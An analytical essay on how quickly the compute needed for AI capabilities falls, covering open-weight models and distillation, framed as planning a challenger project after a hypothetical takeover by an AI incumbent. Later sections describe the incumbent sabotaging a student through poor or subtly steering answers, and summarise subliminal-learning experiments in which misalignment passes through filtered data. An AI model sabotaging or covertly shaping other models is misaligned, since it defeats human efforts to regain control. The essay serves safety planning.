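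Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by Scher's estimate. Seven and a half months later, the company's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with 7.8 × 10^23, an 11-fold reduction that would come to about 47-fold over a full year at the same rate. The newer model wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the same tests, which fits Shah's point about reasoning. But the two models also scored about the same before post-training, so reasoning can't account for all of the saving.

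The other method fits an equation to many models at once. In its simplest form,

capability = k × log10(training compute) + b

where k is the number of points that ten times the compute adds, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of 10^(Δb/k). Suppose better software adds 5 points a year. If k is 10, this is worth a factor of 3.2, and if k is 5, it is worth a factor of 10. So a modest error in k changes the answer a lot. To estimate k, researchers need models that share the same methods and differ only in compute, and few developers publish such families. A 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues had to rely on 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama.

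The standard historical estimate comes from a 2024 paper by another team that included Ho. They fitted a similar model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of capability fell by a factor of about three each year. The table also includes a 2025 estimate by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, and Ho's overall guess from his 2026 review, which gathers most of these figures.

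| Estimate | Stage of training | Yearly fall in compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3x | 1.5x–64x (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3x | 2x–40x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 2x–50x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simple regression | Mostly pretraining | 20x | 7x–40x (95%) |
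| Ho and colleagues, 2025, lines on a graph | Mostly pretraining | 10x | 2x–400x (full range) |
| Scher, 2025, overall guess | Mostly pretraining | 20x | 2x–200x (80%) |
| Ho, 2026, overall guess | All training | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

Ho acknowledges that this evidence is weak. His 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false. Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. None of the estimates fully captures post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. This is a big omission, since Ho and a co-author estimated elsewhere that the early reasoning models' gains on some science and mathematics tests were equivalent to using about ten times the compute, though that improvement may have been a one-off.

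Estimates from different methods support a rate of at least several-fold a year. Ho also compares OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, with its much later gpt-oss-20b, which used the same amount of training compute and scores far higher on a general knowledge test. He calculates that this implies a saving of 2x to 5x a year. Price data also support a fast rate. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year from 2023. However, that is the cost of running a model, and it falls when chips get cheaper as well as when software improves.

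Threefold is a reasonable figure for the long history of pretraining. For catch-up in recent years, Ho's tenfold seems about right as a central guess, but a plan that depends on the true rate being at least tenfold has perhaps an even chance of failing.

### A forecast and its result

Scher and Shah both made checkable forecasts, starting from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. Epoch AI put its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and it scored 65.9 in Scher's data. Both predicted the least training compute that any model scoring 65 would have used by 29 September 2026. Scher's prediction was 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah's was 3 × 10^23, about a 13-fold reduction, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

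In January 2026, version 4.0 of the index replaced the version Scher had used, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and several more revisions followed before the deadline. The new tests were much harder. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the top scores fell from 73 on the old scale to 50 or below on the new one. A score of 65 on the new scale is therefore not comparable to a 65 on the old one, but readers can still check whether a model trained with less compute matched DeepSeek's on the same version of the index.

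Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored higher than the DeepSeek model while using only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Doubleword's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* lists its score on version 4.0 as 43, and Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* lists the DeepSeek model at 32.9. Alibaba released the Qwen model on 16 April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B*.

That comparison may set the bar too low, because the 65.9 may belong to V3.2, the successor to V3.2-Exp. DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V3.2*, and Scher collected his data about two weeks later. On version 4.0, V3.2 scored roughly 42, about nine points more than V3.2-Exp. If the best models' scores fell from 73 to about 50, a fall from 65.9 to 42 is more plausible than a fall to 33. Qwen's 43 is still slightly higher than 42.

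The best guide to the Qwen model's training compute is the older Qwen3-30B-A3B, which also uses about 3 billion parameters per token and which Scher estimated took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If the newer model took about the same, the compute required had fallen nearly fivefold in less than seven months. The 7.8 × 10^23 figure is higher than either man's central forecast but inside both intervals. Some other model may have needed less compute by September, in which case the fall over the full year was larger.

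The rule from the first section shows how far off that compute figure could be. A model with 3 billion active parameters would need about 56 trillion pretraining tokens to reach the top of Shah's interval and 17 trillion to match his central forecast. Heavy reinforcement learning would add to the compute. So the outcome is good evidence against very slow catch-up, but not enough to distinguish a rate of 10 from a rate of 20.

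The scale kept changing afterwards. A later Doubleword page gives the same Qwen model a score of 18.2 on version 4.3. A forecast in ECI points would be easier to settle. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* lists an ECI score of 144 for the model of that name.

Two other results from 2026 show how parameter counts and pretraining estimates can mislead. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, was amazed that a model with 27 billion parameters had come within a point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. But a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. If it uses all 27 billion parameters for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens, it needs about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Artificial Analysis (2026) also scored an update to DeepSeek V4 Flash ten points above the April version, which has an identical architecture.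 Further training of some kind presumably produced that gain, and an estimate that counts only pretraining would omit the compute it used.

### Gains that grow with scale

All of these rates treat software progress as a single multiplier that applies to everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without each of the main improvements of the past decade and measuring how much compute each one saved.

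Most of the changes tested saved less than a factor of two in compute. All the changes together saved a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the standard type of language model before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues had estimated a total saving of a factor of 22,000 for the same period.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The first was the switch from LSTMs to the transformer, the design nearly all language models now use. The second was a correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and data. An influential 2020 rule, named after its lead author Kaplan, put too much compute into model size. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule increases both in equal proportion as compute grows. The two rules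 give similar results at small scale but diverge as runs get larger.

The total saving over an LSTM then depends on how much compute the developer has:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Total saving, 2012–2023 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | about 20x | 1.3x |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | about 3,360x | 2.1x |

At the larger scale, the transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

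The larger figure is extrapolated from experiments whose biggest transformers had 29 million parameters, so it is reliable only if the curves hold for another four or five orders of magnitude of compute. A small error in the LSTM's slope would grow over that range, although the two changes still account for most of the gain when the gap between the slopes is 25% wider or narrower. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, and better settings might shrink the gap. The experiments also leave out better data, post-training and everything after 2023. Ho, who takes the idea seriously, notes that it does not explain why models improved so much during 2025 without much growth in training compute.

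The two changes are no obstacle for a challenger using 10^25 FLOP or more, because both are public, both are already part of 2026 methods, and the project would be large enough to get the full benefit. Later savings could be a problem if they require even larger runs. Suppose the leaders discover a method that cuts compute by a factor of four in a run of 10^27 FLOP but only 1.5 in a run of 10^25. Someone tracking the leaders would report fourfold progress, and a 10^25 FLOP project that planned on it would end up with well under half the effective compute it expected.

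Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this distortion is small when developers measure progress every few months. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and another with 3 × 10^25 the next. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the second model, so the new ones appear to cut compute 3.3-fold. If the company tested them at the old scale, it might find a saving of only 2.5-fold. The gap is modest because compute only tripled. However, Davidson is considering a developer whose compute stays constant. A challenger with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would use the new methods at a scale 100 times smaller, where the gap could be much larger.

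A more basic problem with projecting old rates forward is that the measured rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers. A project that already trains transformers can't gain again from switching to them.

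### What the estimates mix together

The physicist Steven Byrnes, who says that he has no experience of training language models, sorts the sources of progress into types in Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. The rest of what people call algorithmic progress is a mixture:

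- methods that let models handle long texts, which he considers important but cannot quantify
- optimisations for particular hardware, which might save a factor of 20 over a careless first version and perhaps 3 later on
- better training data, including the outputs of stronger models
- new kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, that add abilities more than they save compute

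Optimisations can reduce compute only so far, because no chip can run above its peak speed. They are also easy to count twice. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that part of this was engineering work that kept utilisation at its usual level on new, larger clusters, which an outsider would record as growth in compute. The conversion to chips here already assumes 40% utilisation, so good engineering counts as a further reduction only if it raises utilisation above that.

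As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, optimisations 2.5 and better data 8. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of FLOP needed, so if this guess is about right, that number fell by a factor of 40 over seven years, or 1.7x a year. This is far below the recent catch-up estimates, but nanochat is tiny and leaves out much of what has improved at larger scales.

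Several people think that better data explains most of the fall in compute. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, observes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's much weaker Llama 2, but was trained on different data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, and Qwen3 on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and benchmark-style questions. Millidge offers this view as a judgement from experience, and proposes testing it by training old and new recipes on old and new data, with the same compute.

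Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined a public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Multiplying the separate savings would give 44x, so the two seem to overlap in compute terms, even though their effects on the benchmark score mostly add up.

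These runs were about ten million times smaller than the challenger's. Patel and Han think that careful filtering may matter less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text, and that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible. Their experiment leaves out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, where much of the recent progress has been. It supports Millidge's view of pretraining at small scale but doesn't show whether that view holds at 10^26 FLOP.

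If better data accounts for most of the fall in compute, a project can't assume that the measured savings apply to the work it needs done. Data aimed at exam questions reduces the compute needed to reach a given exam score. A challenger that has to find flaws in computer networks needs data about those flaws. It might save more compute than the benchmarks suggest if it collects the right material, or less if it relies on public datasets made for other purposes. Good data also takes money and expert time, so some of the fall in compute was a switch to another expensive input. Millidge put the revenues of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell human-made training data, at around $1 billion each in 2025.

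### Who keeps the gains after a takeover

Every published rate was measured while thousands of researchers were sharing results, renting chips and copying each other. A takeover might end that, and the challenger could then count mainly on the reductions in compute that had already been achieved.

Published methods are the least likely to be lost, because papers, training code and public datasets are easy to copy and an incumbent can't make people forget them. For example, the recipe and dataset that Patel and Han used for 2025 are both public. A government that wanted to be able to train a challenger later could store copies offline now for very little money.

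Anthropic credits much of its recent progress to better algorithms, which it has not released. If the incumbent arose inside a leading company, it would know that company's methods, but the challenger would have them only if the right employees joined the project and either remembered enough or brought the code. The challenger would have the same problem with proprietary data, which is harder to remember.

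Later progress might stop, or it might continue only for the incumbent. There were signs of this split in 2026. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, examined public records for training a small language model and an image classifier as efficiently as possible. AI systems had contributed to both series, but neither showed a clear acceleration. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from a METR investigation that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate. The two findings are not directly comparable, because the public records cover small problems that may be close to their limits. If the split is real, a growing share of new methods never reaches outsiders even before a takeover, and an incumbent that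 automates its research would keep all its new methods to itself.

The saving then depends on how long outsiders had to make the incumbent's level cheaper before shared progress ended. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year and they had T years, the challenger needs the original compute divided by r^T. This table applies the formula to a level that first took 10^27 FLOP:

| Yearly fall | H100s for 90 days, after 6 months of progress | H100s for 90 days, after a year of progress |
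|---|---|---|
| 2x | 230,000 | 160,000 |
| 3x | 190,000 | 110,000 |
| 10x | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 50x | 45,000 | 6,400 |

Without such a period, the project needs the full 320,000 H100s regardless of the earlier rate, unless its own researchers find improvements. A year's delay might cut the chip count tenfold before a takeover, but afterwards it might not reduce the count at all while the incumbent grows stronger.

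A cautious planner would assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year until the takeover and not at all afterward. Tenfold a year is a fair central guess for the period before the takeover, but it already includes savings from distillation, because Scher and others included distilled models in their estimate. Subtracting a separate saving for distillation would count part of that gain twice.

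## What open models and distillation save

A challenger project can reduce the compute it needs by training an open-weight model further, which spares it the original pretraining, or by distilling from a stronger model. It would probably do both, but the two methods save different amounts and have different limits.

### The compute inside a downloaded model

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many open models. The table lists some of the leading ones, with their ECI scores and the number of H100s that could repeat the training in 90 days.

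| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 | 1,100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 | 1,300 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2 (update) | Moonshot AI | September 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 141 | 960 |
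| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | 1,400 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | 1,900 |

These models took little compute to train by the standards of the closed frontier. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-5, a closed model from August 2025, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came within two ECI points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute.

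Moonshot released the weights of a much bigger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of its training compute. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, but not the number of training tokens. Moonshot's earlier models give some idea of that number. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for the original K2, and K2.5 added about 15 trillion more. Counting six operations per active parameter per token reproduces Epoch AI's compute estimates for both models. The same rule gives about 10^25 FLOP for K3 if it was trained on as many tokens as K2, 1.9 × 10^25 if on as many as K2.5, and 3.1 × 10^25 if on 50 trillion.

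Reports about Moonshot's hardware also put a loose ceiling on the compute used to train K3. Moonshot trained it on 20,000 Nvidia chips in Alibaba's cloud, according to a Bloomberg story that The Next Web summarises. The chips were reportedly H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, so they could deliver about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The ceiling is loose because the White House says Moonshot also used newer Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. A guess of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 6,400 H100s for 90 days, fits both kinds of evidence, but the true figure could be half that or three times as much.

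### The price of training it further

Estimates for models that share a base show roughly how much compute further training takes. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, mainly with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The May 2025 version of R1 took about 21% more compute in total than V3 and scored nine ECI points higher. Kimi K2 Thinking took 40% more than K2 and scored four points higher. K2.5 took 93% more than K2, because Moonshot in effect repeated the pretraining on new data, and scored seven points higher.

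So further training has used between a fifth of the original training compute and nearly the same amount again. For a base model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1,300 to 6,400 H100s for 90 days. If the smaller programme were entirely reinforcement learning, which has lower utilisation, it would need 4,000 to 5,000 H100s instead of 1,300.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a recent example of how much post-training can improve an existing model. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a post-trained version of K3. About three months after K3 came out, K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, apparently without a new pretraining run. Because the index is general, this is weak evidence about K3.1 Pro's ability to attack computer networks.

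Small training runs can also change a model's scores. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running AI models, trained K3 for 12 hours and raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, from 43.3% to 76.7%. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The gain is probably less impressive than it looks. K3 normally scores 93.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, so its low starting score on school mathematics suggests a restrictive set-up, and the run may have mostly taught the model to work within it.

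Memory sets a minimum size for the cluster. At two bytes per parameter, K3's weights take up 5.6 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 70 H100s. Full training needs more memory because it involves more than the weights. Applied Compute, a company that trains models for customers, also stores the gradients, two running averages and a high-precision copy of the weights. In the number formats it lists, these add 12 bytes per parameter, or 34 terabytes, which it moves to the servers' ordinary memory. By streaming data through the chips instead of holding it all there at once, the company cut the number of chips needed for each copy of the training system by about 40%. A project with a few dozen H100s could not train K3 in full, but one with a few hundred perhaps could.

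The value of a free base depends heavily on how far the project wants to go beyond it. Suppose that the base contains 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that the project's own methods are no better than the ones that produced it, and that compute added later is as useful as compute spent at the start. The project then saves 2 × 10^25 FLOP whatever its target is:

| Compute needed from scratch (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days, from scratch | H100s for 90 days, from the base | Saving |
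|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^25 | 8,000 | 1,600 | 80% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 16,000 | 9,600 | 40% |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 26,000 | 20% |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 310,000 | 2% |

The lower rows overstate how much the base model saves. A model designed for 2 × 10^25 FLOP has too few parameters to make good use of fifty times as much compute, so a project aiming for that scale would do better to train a new model from scratch.

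### How far the open models trail

Analysts usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago a closed model first reached the level of today's best open one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a scale that Artificial Analysis built to compare models across generations. Epoch AI uses the ECI. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks, including eight private ones whose questions developers can't see. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, estimate the gap in cybersecurity.

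| Estimate | Skill | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models* | General, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | General, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, on a model from June 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

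Part of the difference comes from the choice of date, because the gap is smallest on the day an open model comes out and then widens until the next release. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's scale, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. A month later the gap was 93 days, and the best closed model scored 368. At release, R1 had been 130 days behind and K3 had been 95 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so a government that refused to build on a Chinese model would have lost about three months.

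Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day in its period, but it is lenient about what counts as catching up. It resamples the benchmark results many times and treats an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model has to score higher than the closed one, the average lag grows from four months to six. Epoch AI also puts the gap at 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, and compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, which also suggests that four months understates the lag.

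The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI thinks open developers may tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks, which would explain why the lag roughly doubles on private ones. Tests also become too easy over time, so SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives each generation its own tests and scores models against the best result of their time. Meta's Llama 2, the leading open model of 2023, scored 39.9 against GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3 was practically level with GPT-4o.

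The cyber results are the most relevant to a challenger. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as a four-month-old Claude model on short, narrow tasks. On tasks in simulated networks, which take a long chain of steps, it matched a Claude model that was seven months old. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so open models may be gaining. CAISI, the American government's testing centre for AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

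Even so, a model this far behind can do real damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the next version, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. To get that ability, a challenger would need no training compute, only chips to run the model.

All of these lags compare released models. If the incumbent began as an unreleased internal model, the true lag is longer by the number of months that model was ahead of public ones. For a system that has to fight over computer networks, it is safer to assume a starting lag of seven months than three.

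Companies might also stop publishing weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026) describes how Meta argued publicly for open models in 2024 and later backed away from them, while the Chinese company Baidu moved in the opposite direction. But anyone who has already downloaded a model can keep it, so a government that stored training methods offline for a future challenger could store weights with them.

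### When distillation beats ordinary training

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only from the token that came next in a real text. In distillation as researchers originally defined it, the student learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the one token that came next. If the teacher gives high probabilities to both "sofa" and "couch", the student learns that both words fit.

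Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple and Oxford measured how much this helps. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = T + T^(−c) × [1 + (T / (d × S))^(1/f)]^(−k × f) × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L is the student's loss after distillation, and a lower loss means better predictions. T is the teacher's loss. N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it learns from, and S is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on that many tokens. The other letters are fitted positive constants.

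The student's loss is thus the teacher's loss plus a penalty. The middle bracket depends on how strong the teacher is compared with the student. It accounts for the capacity gap, where beyond a certain point a better teacher produces a worse student because the student can no longer imitate it well. The last bracket shrinks the penalty as the student gets bigger or sees more data. The formula omits the teacher's size and training data because they turned out to matter only through the teacher's loss.

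Whether this saves compute depends on who pays for the teacher. If the teacher already exists and has M parameters, the cost is roughly

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × M × D

where the second term covers running the teacher on every token. A teacher the same size as the student therefore adds a third to the cost of each token, and one three times as big doubles it. If the project has to train the teacher too, it must add six operations per parameter for every token the teacher learns from.

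Busbridge and colleagues find that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training if the teacher already exists or has some other use, and if the compute used to train the student is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training catches up, and with enough data it always does at least as well. A project that would have to train a teacher for a single student would do better to train the student directly.

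This is mostly encouraging for a challenger, which wants a large student, is short of compute, and has teachers available. But the formula describes loss on ordinary web text and is based on models far smaller than K3. It also assumes access to the teacher's probabilities, which a project can get from an open model, while closed models usually provide only finished text. If all the world's stronger models became unavailable or untrustworthy, the project would have to train its own teacher, and distillation would save no compute.

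### What DeepSeek-R1's students kept

Most companies now use "distillation" to mean training a model on another model's finished text. DeepSeek ran the best-known test of this method. It had R1 write out solutions to problems, then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba on those solutions. The table gives the results Epoch AI collected. MATH and AIME are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

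| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A student model with one twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters kept most of R1's ability on MATH. On GPQA, which tests knowledge as well as reasoning, it scored less than half as high as R1 and did little better than guessing among four options.

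The distillation itself took very little compute. Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. For the 14-billion-parameter student, that comes to 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could supply in about ten days. Alibaba had already used 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train the base model, nearly 5,000 times as much. Distillation needs so little compute in cases like this because it brings out and redirects abilities the base model gained in earlier training. Including that earlier training, the student took about 40% of R1's compute and was clearly worse than R1.

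Ho tries to estimate from such cases how much compute distillation saves. The saving is several orders of magnitude on MATH and several-fold on GPQA. The broader evidence is thin. The open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the ones they learn from, and people who compared the answers of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time, but the small models do noticeably worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge. Ho concludes that distillation can bring a developer close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less, and that it saves much more for a narrow skill.

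That seems a fair reading of weak data, and it makes the choice of target matter even more. A general rival might need three to five times less compute. The saving might be much larger for a system that only has to find flaws in one kind of software, if a trusted model that is already good at this can write the training material.

### How much Chinese developers owe to it

The developers behind the largest real-world trial of distillation have not documented it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. It counted more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek.

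According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens this way, or about 7,700 per exchange. If the other companies' exchanges were as long, Moonshot got 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1 billion. MiniMax and Moonshot therefore had far more than the 4 billion tokens that were enough to train the models distilled from R1, but DeepSeek's share looks too small to explain much. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

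People disagree about how much of the Chinese models' success distillation explains. Ho considers it the most convincing of the ways developers with little compute might keep up, but doubts that it could make up for a tenfold shortage. Kimi K3 is the best evidence that other things matter too. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot trained its own nine specialist teacher models, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one model. The company also reports that K3's design uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. On its release, K3 ranked first in a blind comparison of coding ability, ahead of every closed model, which it could hardly have done only by imitating those models.

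Another explanation, which Lambert gives in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, is that Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones but can put a larger share of it into training because AI use in China took off later. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he suggests that closed developers may gain a lasting advantage by training directly on feedback from their users, which others could not get by downloading a model or copying its answers.

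How open models have kept up with closed ones matters to a challenger. If they have done so mainly by learning from closed models, they would fall behind quickly once an incumbent cut off access to the best ones. If they have kept up mainly through their developers' own research, a project that recruited the right people could continue without that access. The evidence fits a mixture, but outsiders can't measure the proportions while companies don't disclose where their training data came from.

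### When the best teacher is the incumbent

Student models seldom outperform their teachers at what the teachers taught them. Busbridge and colleagues saw some students overtake weaker teachers, but in their formula a student's loss cannot fall below its teacher's. To surpass its teacher, a student usually needs training on its own attempts. Lambert points out that reasoning well in many different settings typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which a project would have to run with its own compute.

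After a takeover, the incumbent might be the strongest available teacher. It could refuse to answer, give deliberately poor answers, or give useful answers that change the student in ways the project does not want. Experiments suggest the last can happen even when the answers look harmless.

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before this training. They called the effect subliminal learning. It also occurred when the model writing the numbers had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure computer code. Even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, the copy trained on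 the rest gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none. Training on the misaligned model's worked solutions to school mathematics problems also transmitted the misalignment, even though the researchers kept only correct, harmless-looking solutions.

The transfer mostly failed when teacher and student had different base models. It worked between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which apparently started from the same initial parameters. A mathematical result in the paper helps explain this. If a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs on any subject moves the student towards the teacher.

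Later that year, Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to a small number of tokens where teachers with different biases would have written different things. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly removed the transfer. Even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

A challenger that learns from the incumbent should therefore have a different base model. The incumbent's outputs could most easily pass on its goals to a challenger built on an early copy of the incumbent, from before it became dangerous, even though that copy might be the most capable base the project could find. The same problem arises if the incumbent was built from an open model such as K3 and the project also starts from K3.

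Using a different base model does not make it safe for a challenger to learn from the incumbent. Students also learn from the visible content of their training data, so a challenger trained on subtly flawed code would learn to write it. The teachers in these experiments were also not trying to influence their students. An incumbent that knew its answers would become training data could look for ways to influence the challenger that survive paraphrasing and filtering.

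Models from before the takeover are safer teachers, and people can collect their outputs in advance. A hundred billion tokens of text take up about 400 gigabytes and fit on one cheap drive. Having K3 rewrite 4 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 90 days on one H100, even at a quarter of normal utilisation. The main constraint is the work of deciding what the challenger needs to learn and checking that the material teaches it.

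### How to avoid counting a saving twice

The tenfold yearly fall in required compute already includes savings from distillation, so subtracting them separately would count them twice. A capability that first took 10^27 FLOP to train would take 10^26 FLOP a year later, or 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Dividing by a further five for distillation would give 6,400 H100s, which is too low.

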